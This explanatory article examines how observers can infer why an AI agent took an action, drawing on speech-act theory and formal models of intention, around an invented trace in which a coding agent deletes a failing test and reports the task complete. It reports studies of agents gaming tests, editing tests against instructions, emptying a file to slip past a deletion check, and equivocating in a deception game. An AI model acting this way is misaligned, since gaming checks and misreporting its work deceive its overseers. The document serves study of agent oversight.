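# Inferring the purpose of AI agent actions from observed behaviour

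## What it means to ask what an agent's action is for

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Most agents today consist of a large language model, a program that generates text, connected to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. Inferring the purpose of an agent's action means working out which outcome the agent chose it to bring about, using the record of what the agent did and anything else an observer can inspect. Computer scientists have studied the general problem since the 1980s, under names such as plan recognition and goal recognition. It has become more pressing now that agents work unattended. Products such as Claude Code and Codex can run for hours or days, as Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, and someone then has to make sense of what they did.

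### Actions, tool calls and traces

An action is one step by which an agent changes or queries its surroundings. In software, nearly every action is a tool call. The model writes the name of a program or service and its arguments (which file to open, which words to search for), and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark of how often coding agents exploit the tests meant to check their work, had a command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor and a tool for thinking. The time-ordered record of actions and results is a trace, which many researchers call a trajectory. The trace also includes the model's written reasoning when it is available, and the software that Gao and colleagues built for analysing traces divides every turn into an observation, a thought and an action.

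The trace below is invented. A developer has asked a coding agent to fix the discount calculation in an online shop and leave all tests passing. Each test is a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected value.

| Step | Action | Result returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for "discount" | Matches in pricing.py, test_pricing.py and test_legacy_discount.py |
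| 2 | Open pricing.py | Contents of the file |
| 3 | Run all tests | 40 pass, 2 fail |
| 4 | Change line 27 of pricing.py | File saved |
| 5 | Run all tests | 41 pass, 1 fails, in test_legacy_discount.py |
| 6 | Delete test_legacy_discount.py | File deleted |
| 7 | Run all tests | 41 pass |
| 8 | Report that the task is complete | Run ends |

The agent clearly deleted the test file at step 6, but its reason for doing so is uncertain. The test may have checked a discount rule that the shop dropped long ago, in which case deleting it was ordinary maintenance. The agent may have wanted the results to look good, or it may have been cleaning up a file whose name marks it as a leftover.

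All three readings have some support from real projects. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. They count this as a shortcut, but the title of the developer's post gives the reason as to "stay focused", which sounds more like tidying. Engineers also sometimes want the test changed. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent whose reviewers frequently complained that it had altered the source code when the test was out of date, and notes that in production there is no way to know beforehand which of the two needs the fix. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) and found that human ones modify or delete tests more often than agent-supported ones, so obsolete tests may pile up where agents contribute most. *Merged,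 Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that only three of the 472 fixes that touched tests removed any, so outright removal seems to be rare. That makes a removal worth checking, but it does not favour any of the three readings.

### Operation, purpose, goal, side effect and mistake

The operation is what an action does mechanically, regardless of its purpose. Even identifying operations depends a little on how one counts. *Merged, Not Measured* lists 123 removed test files among the 2,223 that the fixes touched, with 76 of them in two fixes. The figure of three comes from people who read the changes test case by test case. Different operations can also lead to the same result. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), experimenters planted defects in pull requests and told agents to fix any problems the change introduced. Working alone, Anthropic's Fable model removed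 the feature that carried the defect in 44 of 125 runs (35%) and its Sonnet model did so in 31 (25%), which satisfies the instruction literally. The experimenters then added an automatic check for deletions. In one run the agent emptied the file instead of deleting it, which the check did not cover.

An action's purpose is the outcome the agent chose it to achieve, while a goal is the end state that the whole series of actions aims at. In the invented trace, the goal is presumably a correct discount and passing tests, and it fits every reading of step 6.

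A side effect is an outcome of an action that was not the agent's reason for choosing it, whether or not the agent foresaw it. The deletion produces the clean result at step 7 whatever the agent's purpose. That result was the purpose if the agent wanted the results to look good, and a side effect if the agent was clearing out an obsolete test. The distinction owes much to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts, a doctor gives a dying patient a drug for pain, knowing that it will shorten the patient's life. The doctor foresees the death but intends it neither as an end nor as a means. Anscombe rejected the idea that people can turn a means into a side effect by telling themselves that they intend something else. By the same reasoning, if the agent deleted the test to make the results look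 good, a line in the trace about keeping the project clean would not make the clean result a side effect.

Calling an action a mistake presupposes a purpose. Deleting this test was a mistake if the agent meant to clear out dead files and the test was still in use, but it worked if the agent meant to get rid of the failure. Anscombe gives the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, he has made a mistake in what he did, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Anyone who labels traces is in the detective's position and can get the label wrong even when the agent did exactly what it set out to do.

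Even when an agent explains its action, it can be hard to tell whether the action was a mistake or deliberate. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the written task, so any agent that passes has departed from the task. One task was to stop a piece of database software from using outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed and justified it as backward compatibility. A second model, acting as a monitor, accepted this justification. Zhong and colleagues could not say whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

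Whether an action was permitted is a further question. In another of their cases, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been told not to modify the tests, but it reversed a test's condition and left a comment correctly explaining that the original condition could not hold in Python. The edit was unsanctioned, meaning outside what the task allowed, but it may also have been an honest correction.

### One action, several levels

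The agent ran the search at step 1 to find the faulty line. It wanted to find the line so that it could fix the calculation, and it wanted to fix the calculation so that it could finish the task. All three are purposes of the same search, and the agent can have them all at once.

This structure also comes from Anscombe. The second edition of *Intention* (1963) gives the example of a man who moves his arm, and so works a pump, and so fills a house's water supply, and so poisons the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes how asking "Why?" repeatedly reveals the order among these descriptions: he moves his arm because he is pumping, and pumps because he is replenishing the supply. Many other true descriptions fall outside this order. The man may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him, but unless he means to, that is not part of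 what he does intentionally. Likewise, the search at step 1 uses processor time and adds a line to a log, but these descriptions fall outside the order too.

A label for an action means little until the reader knows its level. The developers of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, grouped its command sequences into reproducing a fault, locating the file, locating the line, editing and submitting. Gao and colleagues use a different principle, sorting actions into ten broad classes such as planning, retrieval and executing, which divide into 46 and then 120 narrower ones. One analyst can therefore file step 1 under "locating the file" and another under "retrieval" without contradicting each other.

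The readings of the deleted test share the same immediate action (remove this file) and the same overall goal (finish the task). They differ on what removing the file was supposed to contribute. A labelling scheme that has only commands and overall tasks will record step 6 accurately but will not capture this difference.

### What the observer can see

An observer who has only the actions can still find evidence of their purpose, because each possible purpose implies something about the surrounding steps. In the invented example, the agent never opened test_legacy_discount.py, so any judgement that the test was obsolete rested on a file name and a failure message. It deleted the file right after a failed run and immediately reran the tests, as one would expect if it cared about the result. If it had also deleted other old files, tidying would be a more plausible purpose. How far behaviour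 alone can establish an intention is a question for formal theory.

Other traces also include stated reasoning, the text that a model writes before or between its actions, also known as its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this "a rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and warns that it may not last. Outsiders already have only partial access. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and a count of its length. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but for some models it omitted the reasoning by default. Google displayed the reasoning in its own console but gave programs only an encrypted signature. The text can also misreport what drove the action, which is one reason to run experiments that alter the situation.

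With the fullest access, researchers can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from the activations which of two labels a case belongs to. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to read a model's current sub-goal from its internals and to change the sub-goal by intervening there, with a second model judging whether the readings and the altered output matched the intended sub-goal. Probes depend on labels that can be hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector of deceptive intent requires examples whose intent is already known, and that researchers lack them. A purpose may also have no single internal signature. A chess program can make a certain kind of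 attack so regularly that opponents plan for it, even though nothing inside the program represents that attack, because it chooses each move through a new search.

### Who needs the answer

Developers want to repair the agent, so they care less about a single deleted test than about a tendency across thousands of runs. As Gao and colleagues observe, developers can learn from a success rate that the agent failed, but not how or why. The remedy depends on the agent's purpose at the middle level. An agent that deletes tests because it misjudges which are obsolete needs more knowledge of the project, while one that deletes any test it cannot pass needs different instructions or training, or tests that it can read but not change.

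When a user must accept or reject a single proposed change, whether the test was really obsolete matters more than why the agent acted, although the motive affects how closely the user should check the rest of the work. Investigators looking into damage already done have to decide whether it was the aim of the run, a side effect or a mistake, because the answer helps them judge what else the agent may have touched and whether it is likely to do the same again.

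Courts judge people and companies, so an agent's purpose matters to them at most as a means of establishing what somebody knew or authorised. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* explains that holding people responsible requires asking whether they knew, or should have known, that a given description was true of what they were doing. For example, someone may throw a baseball intentionally but break a window unintentionally. When an AI agent performs the action, the question is about whoever was behind the agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes that the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts under a revocable authorisation, should be answerable, or the agent's owner if no such authorisation is in force. This is a theorist's proposal, not existing law, but it indicates that a court would use a trace to determine whether step 6 fell within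 what the developer had allowed.

### Purpose without assumptions about a mind

We can speak of an agent's purposes without supposing that it has experiences. The standard argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a system from its physics, or from its design, as people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. One can also take what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works for a chess computer, which will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that can be reliably predicted in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".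 *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), by the philosopher Stephen Stich, stresses that this test is pragmatic and does not depend on whether the object really has beliefs. Philosophers still disagree about whether intention is a mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems really have the intentionality people ascribe to them. The functional use of "purpose" is compatible with both points. In this use, saying that the agent deleted the test in order to get a clean result means, among other things, that it would have left the file alone if the test had passed.

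A more damaging objection is that an agent may have no stable purpose even in this thin sense. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and adopt Dennett's stance themselves, say that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can estimate the third. An animal's desires are roughly known, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. Nobody is sure what desires, if any, to assume in a language model, and its beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt or the role it has been given, so the observer knows only its actions. Smith and colleagues also think that when training teaches a model to modify tests so that they pass, the behaviour is probably closer to a reflex than to a plan. Similarly, a dog can learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without having any view about what its owner believes.

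Results from Zhong and colleagues seem to support the objection. They gave models the same contradictory tests under four different instructions. Under the two loosest, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of cases. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Passing tests is unlikely to be a general goal of GPT-5 if three more sentences in the instruction nearly eliminate the cheating. It could still have been the purpose within each run, since a human contractor might also behave differently once the client had said to stop if a test was flawed. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about a model's goals across all its uses than against a claim about one step in one trace.

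Even there, the answer may be limited in detail. Smith and colleagues accept that several attributions can yield the same predictions in every situation an observer cares about, and that there may be no further fact to decide between them. If "tidying" and "removing an obsolete test" both predict that the agent at step 6 would delete the file in the same circumstances, there may be no further difference between the two descriptions.

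## Conceptual analysis: categories made for speech, and where they fail for other actions

To record what an action was for, an analyst needs a set of purposes to choose from. Philosophers of language have been refining one since the middle of the twentieth century, but they made it for speech. Analysts might borrow it for AI agents because these philosophers treat speaking as a way of acting and because an agent's tool calls consist of text. A few kinds of agent action fit the borrowed categories, but most fit badly, for several different reasons.

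### Three layers of an utterance

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three acts that a person performs in speaking. In one of his examples, somebody says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning and using "her" to refer to a particular woman. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, which might be ordering, urging or advising the hearer to shoot. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading the hearer or getting the hearer to shoot.

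An utterance's illocutionary force is what the speaker does in saying it, and people can agree on what the words meant while disagreeing about their force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat.

Austin had a rough test for separating force from effect. A person can warn others by saying "I warn you that the ice is thin", but can't convince them by saying "I convince you that the ice is thin". An observer can therefore establish that a speaker argued for something without finding out whether anyone was convinced. A warning does need one effect, which Austin called uptake. The audience has to hear the words and take them in the right sense, or the speaker has only tried to warn them.

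### Five classes and their direction of fit

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle criticized Austin for classifying English verbs instead of acts and for following no consistent principle. Searle sorted acts into five classes by their point, the psychological state they express and their direction of fit, meaning whether the words have to match the world or the world the words.

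| Class | Point of the act | Direction of fit | State expressed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Commits the speaker to something being the case | Words to world | Belief | Stating, concluding |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World to words | Desire | Ordering, asking |
| Commissive | Commits the speaker to a future action | World to words | Intention | Promising, vowing |
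| Expressive | Expresses an attitude to something already taken as true | None | Varies | Thanking, apologising |
| Declaration | Makes something the case by declaring it | Both | None | Appointing, resigning |

Anscombe's shopper and detective illustrate the difference. The detective can correct a wrong entry by crossing it out, but the shopper cannot fix a wrong purchase by changing his list, because his purchases were supposed to match it.

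Two details of the scheme matter for agents. Searle counts questions as directives, since the speaker is trying to get the hearer to perform a speech act. Declarations usually require the speaker to hold the right position in an institution, such as a church, a court or a company. The main exceptions are declarations about language itself, such as defining a term or naming something.

The "point" of an act in this scheme also differs from its purpose. Searle says that people can state or promise something without trying to produce any effect on the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the aim of a type of speech act to the function of wings, which is flight even though some creatures with wings cannot fly. So a correct label does not establish the purpose of a particular utterance. An agent that asks a developer for a password has made a request, whether it wants the password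 for the task or for something else.

### Intentions that others are meant to recognise

The philosopher Paul Grice tried to distinguish meaning something from merely giving others reason to believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he began from the difference between spots that mean measles and a person who means something by a gesture. Someone who puts on a coat may lead an observer to conclude that he is going for a walk, without meaning that by it. Even intending to influence the observer is not enough for an act to mean something in this sense. A man who leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene wants the police to suspect Smith, but he is not telling them that Smith did it.

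The handkerchief case seems to lack openness, but Grice thought that openness alone was not enough. Herod openly shows Salome the severed head of St John, intending her to learn of the death and to recognise that intention. But he has not told her anything, because she can see for herself that John is dead. On Grice's account, a speaker must intend an effect on an audience, intend the audience to recognise that intention, and intend this recognition to help bring about the effect.

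Other philosophers have found the account too strict. Wayne Davis collected cases in which people mean something without trying to make anyone believe it. Peter Strawson disagreed with Austin's claim that force always depends on a convention. He pointed out that people can entreat one another without following any established procedure, as long as others can recognise what they are doing. The encyclopedia concludes that people perform speech acts by openly committing themselves to something in a particular way. This view still requires openness, which most tool calls lack.

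### From philosophy into software and annotation

Speech-act theory entered software through automated planning. Rodger Kibble's *Communication Breakdown* (2017) traces this to a 1979 paper by Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault. Planning programs describe an action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, and Cohen and Perrault described speech acts the same way. They defined informing and convincing separately, so an agent could succeed in informing another agent without convincing it.

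In the 1990s, researchers built this idea into languages for messages between programs. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) presented the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which is both a message format and a set of rules for handling messages. The project paper *KQML* divides the language into layers for routing, speech acts and content. Every message carries a label for the kind of act it performs. According to *The KQML Language*, the standard labels included ask, tell, deny, delete and subscribe, and communities of agents could agree on more. Even "delete" refers to a message from one agent to another, so it does not describe an agent deleting its own files.

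The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, drew up another such language, FIPA-ACL. Its preliminary library of 2000 had 22 types of message, and FIPA (2002) gave the library the status of a standard. Each type has preconditions, marked FP, and a rational effect, marked RE, which is the outcome the sender is after. FIPA defines a request from agent i to agent j to perform action a as follows:

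```
< i, request(j, a) >
FP:  FP(a)[i\j]  and  B_i Agent(j, a)  and  not B_i I_j Done(a)
RE:  Done(a)
```

The first precondition covers whatever the action itself requires of i's state of mind. The other two are that i believes (B) j is the one who would carry out the action, and that i does not believe j already intends (I) to do it. The rational effect is that the action gets done.

Under a further rule, any agent that observes a message should believe that the sender intends the message's rational effect. FIPA thus stipulated the purpose of each message, which works only if senders choose their labels honestly. Kibble sees another tension in the design, since an autonomous receiver may believe and do what it likes. The specification warned that relying on the definitions alone, without fixed sequences of messages, was "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

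In FIPA's example of a request, agent i asks agent j to open a file called db.txt. FIPA classifies the message as a request but gives no category to opening the file, which is a line of code in another language inside the message. The agent communication languages therefore never classified actions of this sort, which make up most of a modern agent's trace.

People often do several things at once when they speak. ISO 24617-2, the international standard for labelling dialogue acts, first published in 2012, handles this with nine dimensions, including the task itself, feedback, turn-taking and social obligations. Annotators can give one stretch of speech a function in several of them. Someone who answers "Yes, Thursday" supplies a date and also shows that they understood the question. An agent's progress report can likewise inform the user and ask for approval. But all the functions in the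 standard are communicative, so, like Searle's scheme, it has no category for actions such as renaming a variable.

### Coding what agents said in *Among Us*

A recent experiment shows how Searle's classes perform on the speech of language-model agents. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had agents play a text version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates with small tasks to complete, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The agents, all running on Llama 3.2, played 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmate and impostor numbers.

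Google's Gemini model sorted the 34,882 usable utterances into the five classes. Directives made up 99.3% of what crewmates said and 98.1% of what impostors said. Impostors used more representatives, such as denials and explanations (1.7%, against 0.5% for crewmates), and no agent made a declaration.

The near-uniform result is hard to trust. Milkowski and Weninger put directives at 98% overall, but that figure doesn't lie between the shares for the two groups, as an average should. They also ran the classifier three times, and only 40.9% of utterances got the same label every time. If each run had put 98% of utterances in one class, at least 94% would have received identical labels. Two people also labelled a sample of 50 utterances and disagreed on 14, so at least one of them chose something other than a directive in each of those 14 cases. Directives may well make up most of the utterances,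 but probably a smaller share than the published figures suggest.

Deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% of cases labelled identically. Of the utterances that counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal talk), 2.2% were false statements, 0.7% concealed something relevant, and the rest had no usable label. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind, which could account for much of the correlation. No form of deception predicted who won.

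Even calling a statement "deception" assumes something about its purpose. One of the study's examples of equivocation is a player who says they were near the storage room but "didn't really see what happened". A player who truly saw nothing might use the same words. Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that such patterns can come from a model's training and need not reflect intent.

An observer can also learn little from the class of an utterance about which side the speaker is on. "Let's all check Electrical next" is a directive whether a crewmate says it to organise a search or an impostor says it to lead the others away from a body. The moves, kills and votes had no speech-act class, even though ejections predicted a crew victory and the amount of talk hardly did.

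### Ten agent actions

The table below tests Searle's classes on ten common agent actions. A commit message is the note saved with a change to a program, and merging a change adds it to the project's main version.

| Action | Closest class | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Emailing a request | Directive | Well. The recipient has to understand it and may refuse |
| Writing a commit message | Representative | Well. The note can be true or false of the change |
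| Merging a change | Declaration | In part. It gives the change official status, but it also alters the files |
| Paying an invoice | Declaration | In part. It settles a debt under legal and banking rules, even if the payee notices nothing |
| Reading a file | None | The agent puts nothing forward for anyone to accept or obey |
| Deleting a test | None | It works even if nobody ever learns of it |
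| Renaming a variable | Declaration, on the surface | It resembles giving something a name, but the program changes only if the agent edits every use of the old name |
| Creating a scratch file | None | The file is for the agent's own later steps |
| Querying a database | Directive, on the surface | It has the form of a question but no hearer |
| Moving a robot arm | None, as a rule | It has force only as a gesture to somebody |

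These actions are illustrations, not a sample, so the proportions in the table don't measure how often each case occurs. In the invented trace of the deleted test, though, seven of the eight steps fit the speech categories poorly, and only the final report that the task is complete is plainly a speech act.

### Actions without an audience

An agent can succeed in reading a file or deleting a test without anyone taking the action in a particular sense, so uptake plays no part. Austin remarked that anyone who acts perceptibly gives others the chance to learn that they did it, and to draw conclusions about their motives and character. Observers who later read an agent's trace rely on this. But an action can be evidence of a purpose without being addressed to the person who examines it. The deletion may indicate that the agent wanted a clean test result, much as spots indicate measles, but it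 would be odd to ask what the agent was telling anyone by it.

### Success by causing something

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle claimed that a speaker has told a hearer something as soon as the hearer recognises what the speaker is trying to tell him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this claim and points out that sending doesn't work this way. A parcel has not been sent just because the addressee realises that someone is trying to send it. The same is true of deleting, renaming and moving an arm, which all require a change that recognising the intention doesn't bring about.

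Speech also depends on causal steps to take effect. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an uncle on his deathbed is plainly trying to leave his nephew a fortune, but he dies before he can say so, and the nephew inherits nothing. Similarly, an email has to arrive before it can serve as a request. But a request that arrives produces its result through the reader's understanding, whereas deleting a file doesn't require anyone to understand anything.

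The difference affects how observers label actions. Austin noted that if someone asks what a man did, "He shot the donkey", "He fired a gun" and "He moved his trigger finger" may all be correct. For speech, English has verbs that leave out the consequences ("he ordered them to leave") and others that include them ("he got them to leave"). The ordinary names of physical actions are not divided so regularly, and they include some of the consequences or, as Austin adds, the intention behind the action. "Tidied the project", "got rid of the failure" and "deleted test_legacy_discount.py" could all describe the same step of the invented trace, but only the last leaves the purpose open. Annotators who choose either of the others have already assigned a purpose to the step.

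### A query without a hearer

A database query such as "list the customers with unpaid invoices" looks like a directive, particularly if questions count as directives, but the database can respond without recognising what the sender wants. It returns the same rows if somebody ran the query by accident, provided the query is well formed and the sender has permission.

Someone could still call a database a hearer in the thin sense in which Dennett's chess computer has beliefs and wants. Similarly, in *The KQML Language*, a server of stock-exchange data can announce which kinds of message it will handle, as though it were taking part in a conversation. Designers are free to set up such a convention, but it adds nothing to an explanation of how the database responds, because knowing how the database works is enough to predict its answer.

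A tool call that passes a task to another language model counts as a "request", even if its syntax is identical to that of a database query. The second model may misinterpret the task, return a clarifying question or refuse, and its response depends on how the first model words the call. An annotator therefore has to know what receives a call before classifying it.

### Purposes that depend on going unrecognised

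Some agent actions resemble leaving the handkerchief in Grice's example. In an experiment described earlier, an agent emptied a file instead of deleting it, which got it past an automatic check for deletions. If the agent meant to evade the check, its success depended on nobody recognising that purpose. The killings in *Among Us* are similar, since an impostor whom everyone recognises as the killer will probably lose the next vote.

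Speech-act theory can describe some dishonesty. A liar makes an ordinary assertion that expresses a belief he does not hold, so an analyst can describe the lie as a mismatch between the expressed state and the real one. Emptying a file expresses no belief or intention, so the analyst has no expressed state to compare with the real one. Even for speech, the speech-act class describes only what the speaker does openly. Kibble reports a related distinction by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas between speech that aims at understanding and strategic speech, whose intended effects the speaker need not reveal. Searle's scheme has no category for what an agent did not reveal, which is mostly what interests investigators of misconduct.

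### One class or none

An annotator could apply the classes to every step by treating each tool call as an instruction to the computer. The search, the edit, the test runs and the deletion in the invented trace would then all be directives. If the annotator required a hearer instead, none of these steps would have a class. Either way, the labels would not distinguish reading a file from deleting one, or distinguish between the possible reasons for deleting the test.

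A labelling scheme can convey little even about real speech when one label dominates, as in *Among Us*. If 98% of labels are the same and the rest all belong to one other class, a label carries about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with 2.3 bits for five equally common classes.

### Force without words

Defenders of the speech-act approach can point out that it never required words. A threatening look can be a warning, and Austin mentions warning someone by swinging a stick, voting by a show of hands and throwing a tomato in protest. At an auction, a raised hand commits the bidder to a price. An agent's action could have force in the same way. A robot arm that holds out a screwdriver to a worker is offering it, but the same movement above an empty conveyor belt is not an offer, just as speaking only to test a microphone is not a speech act.

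The scheme extends more plausibly to merges and payments, because both depend on institutions. A programmer without the right permissions cannot merge a change into the main version, much as a passer-by cannot name a ship. Austin contrasts kicking a wall with kicking a goal, which requires the rules of a game. Paying an invoice similarly requires more than changing numbers in an account. Marking a bug report as "resolved" fits even better, because it both asserts that the fault is gone and gives the report a new official status. Searle describes this combination in an umpire's call, which is a claim about what happened and also settles the matter for the purposes of the game.

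Still, a merge differs from a pure declaration because the new code runs whether or not anyone accepts the merge as legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a person can take back a claim but not a punch, and a merge resembles both. A project can withdraw the change's official status, but if the code has already overcharged customers, that does not return their money.

File operations can also serve as messages. An agent may leave a note for whoever works on the project next, and in one incident agents left messages for each other. Grice's account suggests distinguishing such files from ordinary ones by asking whether the file would fulfil its purpose if nobody recognised it as a message. A scratch file with intermediate results would, but a note with a request to leave a folder alone would not.

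The speech-act classes cover more actions than the table first suggests, but only actions that have a recipient or are backed by an institution. As with speech, knowing an action's class does not settle its purpose. A merge counts as a declaration whether the agent wanted to deliver a repair or to get the change in before anyone could review it.

### What carries over to other actions

The most useful part of speech act theory to keep is the distinction between what someone does, what it is for and what comes of it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to unfair language models, where earlier writers had used "harm" sometimes for what a system does and sometimes for the consequences. It classifies stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a social group as illocutionary acts, and the strengthening of harmful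 social hierarchies as their effect, so that researchers can measure the two separately. Like the *Among Us* coding, this work concerns generated text. No extension of Searle's classes to tool calls has become established.

Austin's three layers need some rearrangement for agents, because an action's force differs from its purpose. The final report in the invented trace has an operation (sending some text and ending the run), a force (asserting that the task is complete), a purpose (perhaps getting the user to accept the work) and an effect (the user accepts it or checks it first). The deletion has an operation, a purpose and an effect, but no force. A labelling scheme could therefore record force as an extra item, only for actions that somebody has to recognise. Austin also distinguished the intended result of an utterance from results that merely follow, as when a speaker tries to warn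 someone but only alarms him. This distinction between purpose and side effect also applies to actions that don't involve speech.

Searle objected that Austin had classified verbs rather than acts. Classifying tool calls by command name repeats the mistake, since one command can serve many purposes and several commands can serve the same one. Newer taxonomies such as Act·onomy start from agents' traces instead of categories made for speech. They could still adopt ISO 24617-2's practice of allowing several labels for one step.

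Direction of fit helps with the deleted test. Normally, the code has to match the test, as the shopper's purchases have to match the list. An agent that changes or removes a test because the code fails it is like a shopper who crosses out "butter" after buying margarine. But a test for a discount that the shop has abandoned is more like a detective's record that has gone out of date, which should be corrected. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so an observer would want to know whether the agent had found out the shop's current discount rule. In the invented trace, the agent deleted the test without opening the file.

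## Formal theory: when behaviour is enough to establish an intention

To explain why the agent in the invented trace deleted test_legacy_discount.py, an observer needs to define acting for the sake of an outcome and to know what behaviour would show that the agent met that definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have produced several such definitions. They have also proved that some questions about an agent's goals cannot be answered from its behaviour alone, however much of it an observer sees.

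### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as parts of plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends to travel to Paris on Friday has decided to go, so they look for trains, turn down a Friday appointment at home and don't reconsider without a reason. Someone who only wishes to see Paris doesn't have to do any of these things.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the idea a logical form in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their main concept is the persistent goal. An agent has one if it wants something to become true, believes it is not true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. The agent in the invented trace behaved as though it had such a goal. It edited the code, ran the tests, acted again when one still failed, and stopped when all passed. But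 an agent that wanted a correct discount calculation, and believed the failing test was outdated, could have continued and stopped at the same points.

Logics of belief, goals and intention describe how these should fit together once an analyst knows what they are. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that these logics usually take intention as a primitive notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning. They consider such logics unsuitable for judging the intentions of machine-learning systems and instead define intention through the reasons for a choice.

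### The outcome for whose sake an agent acts

Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. By this definition, he intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money without it. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

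To make this exact, they use a structural causal influence model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It has three kinds of variables: decisions, which the agent controls; utilities, which measure how well things go for the agent; and chance variables, which cover everything else. A formula determines each non-decision variable from its causes and some random background conditions. A setting is one complete assignment of values to those conditions. The agent's policy is its rule for making decisions based on what it observes, and the model gives an expected utility for every policy.

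Now suppose that the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′. It intended the outcomes of a set of variables Y if no smaller set would satisfy this inequality:

```
expected utility of π  ≤  expected utility of π′, with Y held at
                          the values that π would have given it
```

On the right-hand side, the analyst holds Y fixed and lets everything else follow from π′. If π′ now does at least as well as π, the reason to prefer π was to get those values of Y.

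Under this definition, what an agent intended by deleting the test depends on what the agent values. Suppose that deleting the file has two results, a clean test report and a tidier project. Either result could be achieved without the other. If the test software skipped this test, the report would be clean with the file still there. If somebody moved the file to an archive where it continued to run, the project would be tidier but the test would still fail. The table gives invented utilities for three agents. The third agent also loses 0.5 utility by deleting the file, perhaps because a reviewer may object.

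| What the agent values | Delete | Leave | Leave, clean report secured | Leave, tidiness secured | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Clean report |
| Tidiness (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Tidiness |
| Both (1 each, minus 0.5 for deleting) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both together |

For the third agent, deleting the file is still better than leaving it if only one result is secured. Securing both raises the value of leaving it to 2, which matches the value of deleting it, so the agent intended both results. Requiring that no smaller set of results would be enough excludes irrelevant effects, such as the extra line the deletion adds to a log.

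All three agents also intended the file to disappear, as a means to an end. If the file had been about to disappear anyway, each could have left it alone and lost nothing. Establishing that the agent removed the file deliberately therefore does not help an observer tell which of the three it was.

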